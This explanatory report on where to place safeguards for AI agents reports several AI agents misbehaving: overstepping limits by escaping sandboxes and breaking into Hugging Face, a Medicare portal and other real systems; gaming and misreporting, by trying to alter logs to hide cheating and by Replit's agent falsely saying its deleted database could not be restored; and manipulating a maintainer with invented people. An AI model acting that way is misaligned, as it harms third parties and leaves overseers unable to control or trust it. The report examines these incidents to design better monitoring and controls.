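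The shortest and longest delays both come from OpenAI. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. In the longest case, its agents got onto the public internet on 8 July, before the Hugging Face attack, and it began to contain them 12 days later, on 20 July.

A harmful run could last longer than OpenAI's 30-minute target, because the 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system detects something concerning, which may be well after the first harmful action. Once the alert arrives, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. If both periods were used in full, the shop would lose $2,700 even if the monitor detected the first refund. OpenAI hasn't reported how often it meets these targets.

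Sampling can add a much longer delay. If the shop reviewed a random 0.02% of its agent's runs, and each wrong refund came from a separate run, it would first find a bad run after an average of 5,000 wrong refunds. That would take about seven days and cost $450,000. If it reviewed 10% of runs, it would find one after an average of ten wrong refunds, or $900. For a steady stream of small losses, the shop would gain far more from reviewing more runs than from responding to alerts a few minutes sooner.

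### Actions that nobody can undo

The loss from a single irreversible action doesn't grow by the minute in the same way. Once the agent has emailed the customer list to a stranger, an alert can only stop the next email. If the agent leaks the payment key, a fast alert helps more, because the shop can replace the key before anybody uses it. How much the shop can save depends on what the recipient still has to do to cause harm.

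OpenAI's paused model is a real example. OpenAI quickly closed the submission the model had posted on GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which a third company was testing. The leaked idea was a harmless training technique, but OpenAI could not have taken back a secret either.

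Monitoring can still prevent an irreversible action if the preparation takes long enough. The model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, and a monitor reading the sequence could have paused it during that time. OpenAI's later targets allow 30 minutes to send an alert and another 30 to rule out a false alarm. Those steps could take the whole hour, so an automatic pause would be much safer.

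Irreversible actions seem to be rare. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a study by Anthropic, they make up 0.8% of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public API, with emailing a customer as one example. That would be few enough to check each one before it runs and rely on monitoring for many of the others. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise in advance. An email tool is easy to put on a list of tools that need checking, but a script can send an email too.

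### Authorised calls and missing reasoning

Monitoring fails when a harmful action leaves an ordinary record. For example, a poisoned document can trigger an authorised call. Anthropic concludes that a reviewer would have nothing to find afterwards, so it prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them. Its conclusion holds for a log that contains only the calls. If the log also includes the documents the agent read, a reviewer might find the attacker's address in one of them.

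A refund for a parcel that did arrive also looks ordinary in the log, and so does the agent's reasoning if the customer fooled it. The reviewer would again need the delivery company's records.

Monitors also depend on a complete record. Isolating an agent can hide its activity from monitoring software, and the agent may try to alter the record. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face attack sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the observed attempts affected the logs OpenAI's monitors read, which supports storing those logs where the agent can't edit them.

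A model's written reasoning is a weaker record because the model produces it and may leave things out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra treats reasoning monitors as an additional safeguard behind the model's training, and finds that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A company that relies on such monitoring therefore has to retest it for each new model. OpenAI has published data and code from its tests so that other developers can make the same measurements.

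### From an alert to a stop

An alert prevents further harm only if someone who can stop the agent acts on it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but it expanded that monitoring after it knew what had happened. Even a timely page might not have prevented the breach, since on-call staff had investigated an earlier alert, on 27 June, and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now tells staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false.

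The fastest response is an automatic pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how this works in the company's public products. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. When another company's software runs the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. User review also depends on the user's judgement. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee who had pasted in the attacker's prompt might well have told the agent to continue.

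OpenAI is developing a system for its internal evaluations that ends a run if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This applies the fail-closed rule to the human part of the process. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, but according to OpenAI's technical report, staff still have to pause it.

Pausing the agent's loop may not stop everything the agent has started. A script it left running on another machine can keep issuing refunds. If the payment service revokes the agent's credential, it will refuse every request made with it, including the script's. Revocation works best when each agent or session has its own credential, as in Claude Cowork. If the shop's staff and its agent share one payment key, revoking that key stops all refunds, and a manager may hesitate to do that over an uncertain alert.

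Revocation also covers only the credentials that people know about. While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created for themselves. The day before, agents in a separate evaluation had found key material and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to issue a new administrator credential. The shop should check whether its agent could have created any accounts or keys before closing the incident.

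Delayed commitment gives a slow alert time to work. The shop could hold every refund in a queue for an hour before sending it to the payment service, much as the *Kairos* design holds an agent's outgoing effects in a staging area. If the monitor stops the agent after 30 minutes, all 15 wrong refunds are still in the queue and the shop can cancel them. In general, with a hold of *H* minutes and a stop after *T* minutes, the shop loses

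$45 × (*T* − *H*)

or nothing if *T* is no longer than *H*. An hour's hold therefore removes the whole loss when the response takes 30 minutes, but with a response time of 12 days it saves only $2,700 out of $777,600. The hold has to be longer than the time the shop really needs to notice a problem and act. Customers would hardly mind waiting an extra hour for a refund. A coding agent that needs the result of one command before it can choose the next would be almost unusable with the same delay.

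Rollback, or restoring an earlier state, is the last resort. It works well for files in a project folder with version control, or for a container with a recent snapshot, provided the agent can't delete the saved copies. For the shop, it could make things worse. Restoring yesterday's order database would remove the agent's wrong entries, but it would also delete a day of genuine orders. It wouldn't recover the refunded money, and the restored database would have no record of the refunds, so the shop would have to get the list of refunded customers from the payment service.

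## What does a check inside the receiving system add?

A check in the payment service covers every refund, whether an agent, a script or an employee requested it, because all refunds go through that service. For the same reason, after a run of bad refunds, the shop has to get the list of who received the money from the payment service. The check also keeps working if the shop changes its harness or somebody misconfigures the sandbox.

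### Six checks that apply to every caller

Companies used most of these controls for staff and ordinary software long before they had agents.

| Control | What the receiving system refuses or holds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit in the payment service | A refund above $100 without a manager's approval | A false claim for $60 |
| Read-only database role | Any command that changes or deletes data | Reading the data and leaking it |
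| Protected code branch | Changes to the main version of the code without a review | A harmful change that the reviewer overlooks |
| Release by a second person | A payment that only one person has entered | A wrong payment that both people accept |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent erasure until, say, 30 days have passed | A deletion that nobody notices for 30 days |
| Physical interlock | Power to a motor while its guard door is open | A wrong movement behind a closed door |

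A database role is a set of permissions attached to a login. If the role is read-only, the database rejects a command to delete a table, even if the command is otherwise valid and the agent has a convincing reason for it. An interlock can work without software, because opening a machine's door breaks the circuit that powers its motor.

All of these controls depend on what else the caller is allowed to do. If the agent holds the credentials of both people who must approve a payment, it can approve its own payments. Delayed deletion doesn't help if the same login can also empty the archive of deleted files.

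In the Australian gym case, checking who held the reservation before the booking service changed it would have stopped the agent. The same check would also have stopped a human member who tried to take somebody else's place.

### The end-to-end argument

The best-known argument for putting a function at the end of a chain comes from network design. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can be completed only with the knowledge of the applications at the ends of the network. A partial version inside the network may improve performance, but the applications still have to do the job themselves.

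The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network might damage the file, but so might a faulty disk, a bug in the copying program or a crash, and a perfect network would not prevent those other failures. The receiving computer should therefore read the finished copy back from its own disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send the checksum to the first computer. If it matches the checksum of the original, the transfer is complete. If not, the program copies the file again. With this check in place, extra checks inside the network only make repeat copies less common.

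A network at MIT showed what can go wrong without a check in the receiving system. The network checked data on each hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But the data was unprotected inside the gateways, and a faulty one swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

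Earlier checks can still be useful, even though the final check remains necessary. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in a hundred. A file sent as 100 messages arrives complete on only 37% of attempts, and one sent as 500 messages on fewer than 1%. Resending lost messages along the way saves a lot of repeated work.

### Where the knowledge for a refund lies

The payment service is clearly the right place to enforce some refund rules. It records what the customer paid and every earlier refund, so it can ensure that nobody gets back more than they paid.

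Duplicate refunds are an even closer match, because Saltzer and colleagues discuss duplicate requests. Suppose the payment service refunds $40, but its confirmation gets lost. The harness has no record that the refund succeeded, so it sends the request again. The network treats this as a new message. A runtime check in the harness may also allow it, because the harness's records indicate that the first refund failed. The payment service can find the first refund and refuse the second.

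Programmers often handle this by attaching a unique number to each request, so that the service can ignore repeats. That works when the harness retries a request automatically. But if the model makes the request again, the harness may give it a new number, so the shop also needs a limit on the total refunded per order.

The payment service can enforce the $100 limit, but to allow the $900 refund it needs trustworthy evidence that a manager approved an exception. It also can't determine from its own records whether the parcel was lost. The delivery company has the best information, but even its records may be wrong if a driver left the parcel at the wrong house. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and warn designers to identify the ends carefully. In this case, the payment service is the end for checking the amount, while the end for checking delivery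 is closer to the customer's door.

The comparison with networks is weak in three respects:

- A file transfer can check the finished copy and start again if it is wrong. The payment service has to check a refund before the money leaves, because it may not get the money back.
- The file example assumes that both ends want an accurate copy. A shop's customer may be lying and its agent may be following an attacker's instructions. According to Rickard, in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark addressed a similar problem in a follow-up paper in 2000, which recognised that the internet had many users with bad intentions.
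- The inside of a network usually has less information than the programs at its ends, whereas the agent's loop has the whole conversation and the payment service has only a short request. A check in the loop may therefore catch errors that the payment service can't.

The 1984 paper allows for controls along the way that serve a different purpose. It recommends that applications encrypt their own messages, but accepts that a network might also encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from deliberately exposing information. Likewise, a limit in the payment service doesn't replace a boundary that stops the agent from sending out the customer list.

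### The market access rule

Automated trading has a longer record than AI agents do. Trading programs send orders to stock exchanges far faster than people can check them, and a wrong order can become a binding trade almost immediately. In the United States, these orders go through brokers with direct access to an exchange. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, without any checks by the broker. This was known as "naked" access. Some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

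The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. By the time people notice two minutes later, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that controls applied only after a trade were inadequate.

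The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Brokers must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong and orders that seem to be duplicates. The rule covers bursts of orders as well as single orders, so a customer can't avoid a limit by splitting one large order into many small ones, as the agent did with its five $1,000 transfers.

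The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. Its surveillance staff must also get immediate reports of completed trades, so the rule requires monitoring as well as limits.

For a customer's trading program, the broker is the receiving system, but the trade takes effect one step later, at the exchange. The rule puts the check at the last point the broker controls.

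### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital failed to stop its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted this settlement order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send them to trading venues. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function.

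In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that turned on the old function. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, orders that reached this server turned on the old function, which kept sending child orders without counting how many had gone through.

The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

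Knight had checks earlier in the chain, including in its customer interface and its order management system. They were little use because the 212 orders were legitimate and the error came afterwards. According to the SEC, Knight should have had a control just before orders left for the market, such as a comparison of the router's output with its input. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass that information to the router.

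A runtime check may correctly approve an agent's $40 refund, but a bug in the refund tool may then send it a thousand times. A check on the tool call won't catch the repeats, but a limit in the payment service will.

Monitoring also failed at Knight. The company's main risk screen showed positions only after trades had gone through. It raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those too.

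The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a limit that blocked new orders would have stopped the router within about a second. Orders already sent might still have gone through, but Knight would probably have lost only a tiny fraction of the $460 million it did lose. The account also held positions from other sources, so a hard limit might sometimes have stopped legitimate trading.

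The market access rule was already in force. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but the review mostly listed them and didn't consider what would happen if the router failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Replit's deleted database

The best-known AI case of a missing embedded control involves Replit, whose agent builds software from written requests. In July 2025 the agent deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the database setup as the first cause. SaaStr had assumed that the development version of the software used a separate database, but it shared the production database with the live product, so the agent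 had direct access to live data during development.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. The warnings were only text in its instructions, whereas a read-only database role would have rejected the destructive commands.

The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. The agent also said that it had "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A model's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence of the cause, and this agent was also wrong about recovery. After an incident like this, the user should check the database's backups without relying on the agent's advice.

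Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". He also announced better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as initially a beta feature.

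*Development and production*, Replit's current documentation, describes a design in which the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published app connects to a separate production database. To examine live data, the agent uses a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. The separation of the databases is a boundary because it determines which database the agent reaches. The read replica is an embedded control because it rejects any deletion the agent sends.

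"Categorically" is still slightly too strong. The agent writes the published app's code, and the app has to be able to change the production database. If the agent writes a function that deletes the wrong customers and the user publishes it, the app can later delete them. Separate databases give the user a chance to catch the mistake, but only if someone tests the app before publishing it. The separation presumably wouldn't apply if a user gave the agent the password to another live database that Replit doesn't manage.

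### Signed permission for a purchase

A payment service can enforce a limit with its own records, but it needs outside evidence that a person wanted a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a shopper has authorised. The shopper signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement hasn't changed since.

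In the original design, a shopper who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If the agent tries to pay for a different basket, the signature no longer matches. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later signs a mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price. The merchant and the payment companies can use the mandate to check the purchase without trusting the agent's account of the conversation.

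The online shop could use the same idea for its refunds. When a manager approves the $900 refund, the manager's own device would sign the order number and the amount, and the payment service would refuse any large refund without a valid signature. A hijacked agent couldn't forge the approval or use it for another order, as long as the agent couldn't access the signing key. The payment service would also have to accept each approval only once.

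A signature proves that somebody gave permission, but the permission may still be unwise. A mandate for "running shoes under $120" also covers a pair that doesn't fit. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee willingly ran the attacker's prompt, and a similar victim might also sign a mandate for a bad purchase.

### Robots and the checks inside machines

A robot's mistakes can injure people within a fraction of a second, so the location of its checks matters even more. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a separate software layer between an AI agent and the robot it controls. The agent requests a skill, such as grasping an object. The layer checks whether the agent may use that skill in the current setting, and can reduce the force or speed before the robot starts. While the robot moves, a monitor compares the robot's sensor readings with the rules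 and can pause the robot, return it to a safe position or call a person.

| In the proposed layer, upstream of the robot | In the machine or its controller |
|---|---|
| Permission to use a skill | Fast collision avoidance |
| Adjusting force and speed before a movement | Control of the motors from moment to moment |
| Watching the movement and ordering a pause | Hardware interlocks |
| Human approval, recovery and records | |

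Qin and colleagues assign the checks in the right-hand column to the machine because sending a message to another program and waiting for a reply might take too long. They don't test those checks.

Their experiments used a simulated robot arm on a moving base, with 1,000 trials per method. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised requests, compared with 59.5% when each skill had only its own built-in checks. It didn't reject any legitimate requests, but Qin and colleagues point out that the distinction between permitted and forbidden actions was unusually clear in the simulation.

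Problems that began during a movement were harder to catch. The watcher detected 61.3% of them, built-in checks detected 35.1%, and two methods that only checked requests beforehand detected none. The watcher detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it did not use that signal outside settings designed for sharing space with people.

These results don't show that an upstream check works better than one in the machine. The built-in checks were part of software skills, not hardware interlocks. The 61.3% also follows largely from an assumption, because the researchers assigned the watcher a 30% to 90% chance of detecting each problem, depending on the setting, with an average of 60%. On an actual robot, the detection rate would depend on the sensors and software.

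The paper also contains a proof that no request can bypass the layer, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from that layer. The robot itself has to enforce this by rejecting all other commands, so the upstream design depends on a control embedded in the robot.

### When the system lacks the reason or the right limit

The receiving system can enforce many rules without a record of why the agent is acting, though the lack of one is a common objection to embedded controls. Whatever the explanation, a customer shouldn't get back more than they paid, and an agent that writes reports shouldn't be able to delete a customer database. Where the reason does matter, the request can carry signed evidence, or a party with better information can do the check.

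The market access rule divides checks in a similar way. A broker may use a written contract to assign certain legal checks to a customer, if that customer is also a registered broker and has better access to the person behind the order. The first broker remains responsible for those checks, and it can't hand over the financial limits. Similarly, the shop could check the parcel's status in its own software and leave the limit on the amount with the payment service.

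Many older systems don't support limits as fine as these. Basu told Help Net Security that most companies designed their controls for human users and traditional applications. An old billing program may only be able to allow or block all refunds from an account. An hourly cap may never have been necessary because a clerk could type in only so many refunds an hour.

The shop can put a small service in front of the old billing program, build the refund limit into that service and give it the only credential that permits refunds. This works only if the billing program rejects refund requests from every other route, including forgotten staff accounts. A simpler option is to pay refunds from a separate account that holds only a few thousand dollars. The bank then enforces a limit without changes to the billing program, though honest customers will have to wait if the account runs out.

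### When the rules differ or the limit is too loose

With many systems, the rules can also become inconsistent. The payment service might stop refunds at $100 while the billing program allows $500, and an agent refused by one may try the other. Basu argues that a company with a thousand agents needs consistent rules within the agents' workflow, before any request reaches a destination. He proposes a shared policy engine that connects to each agent framework through an adapter. But he also says that some frameworks offer no reliable point to intercept a tool call, so his approach can leave gaps too.

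A shared rule and local enforcement are compatible. The shop could keep one written limit, apply it in every system that can issue refunds and regularly send each system a test refund of $101. Knight's experience suggests that the list of systems needs checking too. Its written description of its controls left out a trading desk for nearly a year after the market access rule took effect. That desk lost almost $7.5 million in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading.

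A limit can also be in place everywhere but set too high to have any effect. Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a financial firm that set its controls "so high that it rendered them ineffective". According to the SEC, the firm's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

A wrong action that stays within a sensible limit still goes through, but the limit can reduce the total loss. If the payment service capped refunds at $6,000 a day, the shop could lose no more than that each day to the faulty agent, instead of $64,800 in $90 refunds. Honest customers may also have to wait until the next day for their refunds. If nobody investigates for 12 days, the shop could still lose $72,000.

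## Which layer noticed the agent incidents of 2026, and when?

In the best-documented agent incidents of 2026, it took between an hour and about three months for anyone to notice what the agents had done. Most of these agents belonged to AI companies or a government institute, which were training or testing them without the usual safeguards. Testers switch safeguards off to measure the most a model can do, because a model that keeps getting blocked looks weaker than it is. As far as the published accounts show, no runtime check was holding back tool calls in these runs. So the incidents provide evidence about boundaries, monitoring and receiving systems, but not about how well a runtime check would have worked.

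### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran in isolated containers with separate limits on network access and could fetch software from an internal package store. A security monitoring tool watched the research systems. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work. The tests ran without Auto-review.

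The first warning came on 26 May, when agents in research runs got internet access that OpenAI had not meant them to have. An internal team noticed at about the same time, and also saw an agent using the package store as a message board. OpenAI doesn't describe any action that followed.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, the monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the test and worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and to reach other systems. On-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe for weaknesses, so staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

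Late on 4 July the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed. Monitoring raised another alert on 5 July, and this time responders found that someone had taken over the store. They took it offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. But the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board, which the responders to the June alert had identified.

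Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The boundary blocked some attempts. The rebuilt store had rejected three requests for outside addresses on 6 July, and the network controls blocked another agent on 9 July before it found a different route. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert between 5 July and 19 July.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's permissions limited some of the damage. For example, one agent used a stolen credential to request information about the wider system, but the request failed because the credential covered only one machine. But other agents found more powerful credentials.

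Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed its agents' role only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

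OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's internal store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also created a new administrator account. An agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34.

This alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Responders linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. So Hugging Face, which owned the receiving system, detected the break-in first, and OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement while investigating something else.

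### Detecting and acting

OpenAI's delays had two causes. In late May and on 27 June, people knew that agents were doing things they shouldn't, but the activity continued. OpenAI needed a rule about when to stop a run and a way to make sure the right people heard about the message board. More sensors wouldn't have helped, because the responders to the June alert already had a fairly accurate picture of what was happening.

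The response on 5 July was faster, but it came after the agents had crashed a service, and it fixed only the weaknesses responders knew about. Resuming the tests two days later was another failure to act on what was already known. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The main failure from 8 to 19 July was in detection. Agents were on the internet for 11 days without an alert, although the boundary had blocked at least one of them. Following CoSAI's advice to send an alert whenever a boundary blocks something might have helped. But agents in a hacking test may run into blocks constantly, so staff would need a way to pick out the serious ones.

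On 19 July, detection worked, but the response was slow. OpenAI later set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. Had that limit been in place, the runs would have stopped by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

It is less clear whether an earlier stop would have prevented the break-in. The run that staff let continue on 27 June was not the one that attacked Hugging Face two weeks later, so stopping that run alone might have changed little. Acting in May might have mattered more, because the model behind most of the attack was trained while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of its training runs.

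### OpenAI's tests after the incident

OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards in its public products would have helped. It ran Auto-review, the second model that judges risky requests in Codex, on a set of recorded runs from the incident. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from a public product. OpenAI names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another, so it isn't clear which product it tested.

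Both results are encouraging, but a live test would be stronger evidence. OpenAI chose recordings in which it already knew something had gone wrong. It doesn't say how many it used, or how often Auto-review would have flagged runs in which the agent did the test as intended. A reviewer that objected to every hacking step would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The same problem affects OpenAI's claim that its customer safeguards would have marked the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Those safeguards look for dangerous hacking, and the test asks for hacking.

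A recording also can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked. In a live run, the agent will try something else, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be very persistent. If a reviewer blocks 90% of harmful attempts and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, at least one gets through about 88% of the time. A test on a recording could also understate the protection, since blocking one early step might have prevented everything that followed. Only a live test can show which effect is larger.

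After a check flags an action, something also has to stop it. Auto-review can block an action by itself, which is an advantage over the alert of 27 June.

The 100-fold reduction comes from changing the model's tendencies, not from checking its actions. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If 5% of runs had involved an attempt, a 100-fold reduction would leave about five in 10,000. That is a big improvement, but in July the agents shared what they found, so a single success could help many other agents.

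OpenAI also stands to benefit from these results, because they suggest that its customers were never at similar risk. An outside group could make the results much more convincing by running the same model live, with and without each safeguard, in a sealed copy of the test.

### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

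The main control was a boundary that should have blocked internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, left the connection on. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The models had their safety training but none of the classifiers or monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 had obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.

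In these cases, the evidence existed for up to three months before anyone looked for it. Sampling would probably not have helped, because the six runs were about one in every 23,500, and a random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of them.

A monitor reading the models' reasoning as they worked would have seen plenty of warning signs. In all four runs of the first incident, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that what it was about to do would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In the third, an internal research model decided that its target was real and stopped by itself, but it had already broken in. It isn't known how many false alarms such a monitor would produce, since models in harmless tests may often wonder whether their surroundings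 are real.

In the second incident, a receiving system also acted quickly. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's malware scanner. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. PyPI's check limited the damage but didn't prevent it, and Anthropic didn't learn what had happened until its review in July.

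Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all this behaviour. It published no test to support this, so the claim is weaker evidence than OpenAI's reruns.

### One hour at AISI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded faster than any other operator. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents from seven models attempted hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems, but deliberately gave them internet access and had the model developers' cyber classifiers switched off.

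AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

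AISI's task was easier than the one OpenAI's staff faced in June, because it had far fewer runs to check and its staff found something plainly unacceptable almost at once. It was also lucky, since an agent that used only ordinary connections to GitHub might not have triggered the alert. AISI says live monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

A check in the receiving system stopped the malicious code. The project required a human maintainer to approve changes, and the maintainer refused this one. The agent had invented several people to pressure the maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

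AISI and OpenAI both suspect that impossible or nearly impossible tasks push agents towards such behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator who can't monitor every run closely could start with runs in which the agent is stuck, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

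### The Medicare portal

The victim that waited longest for a warning suffered little direct harm. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent running without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal. The portal was run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. The agent had read summary statistics, file names and parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file on the server.

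Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal's blocks refused the agent but that it found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Nobody at the agency noticed the refusals or the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the break-in. An agent can keep trying after a refusal, so a receiving system that refuses requests also needs to alert someone when the same caller tries repeatedly.

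OpenAI found the incident in the review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
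- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, staff found it in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, after a weekend, the agency confirmed that the flaw was real.
- Nine days after the email, the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident.

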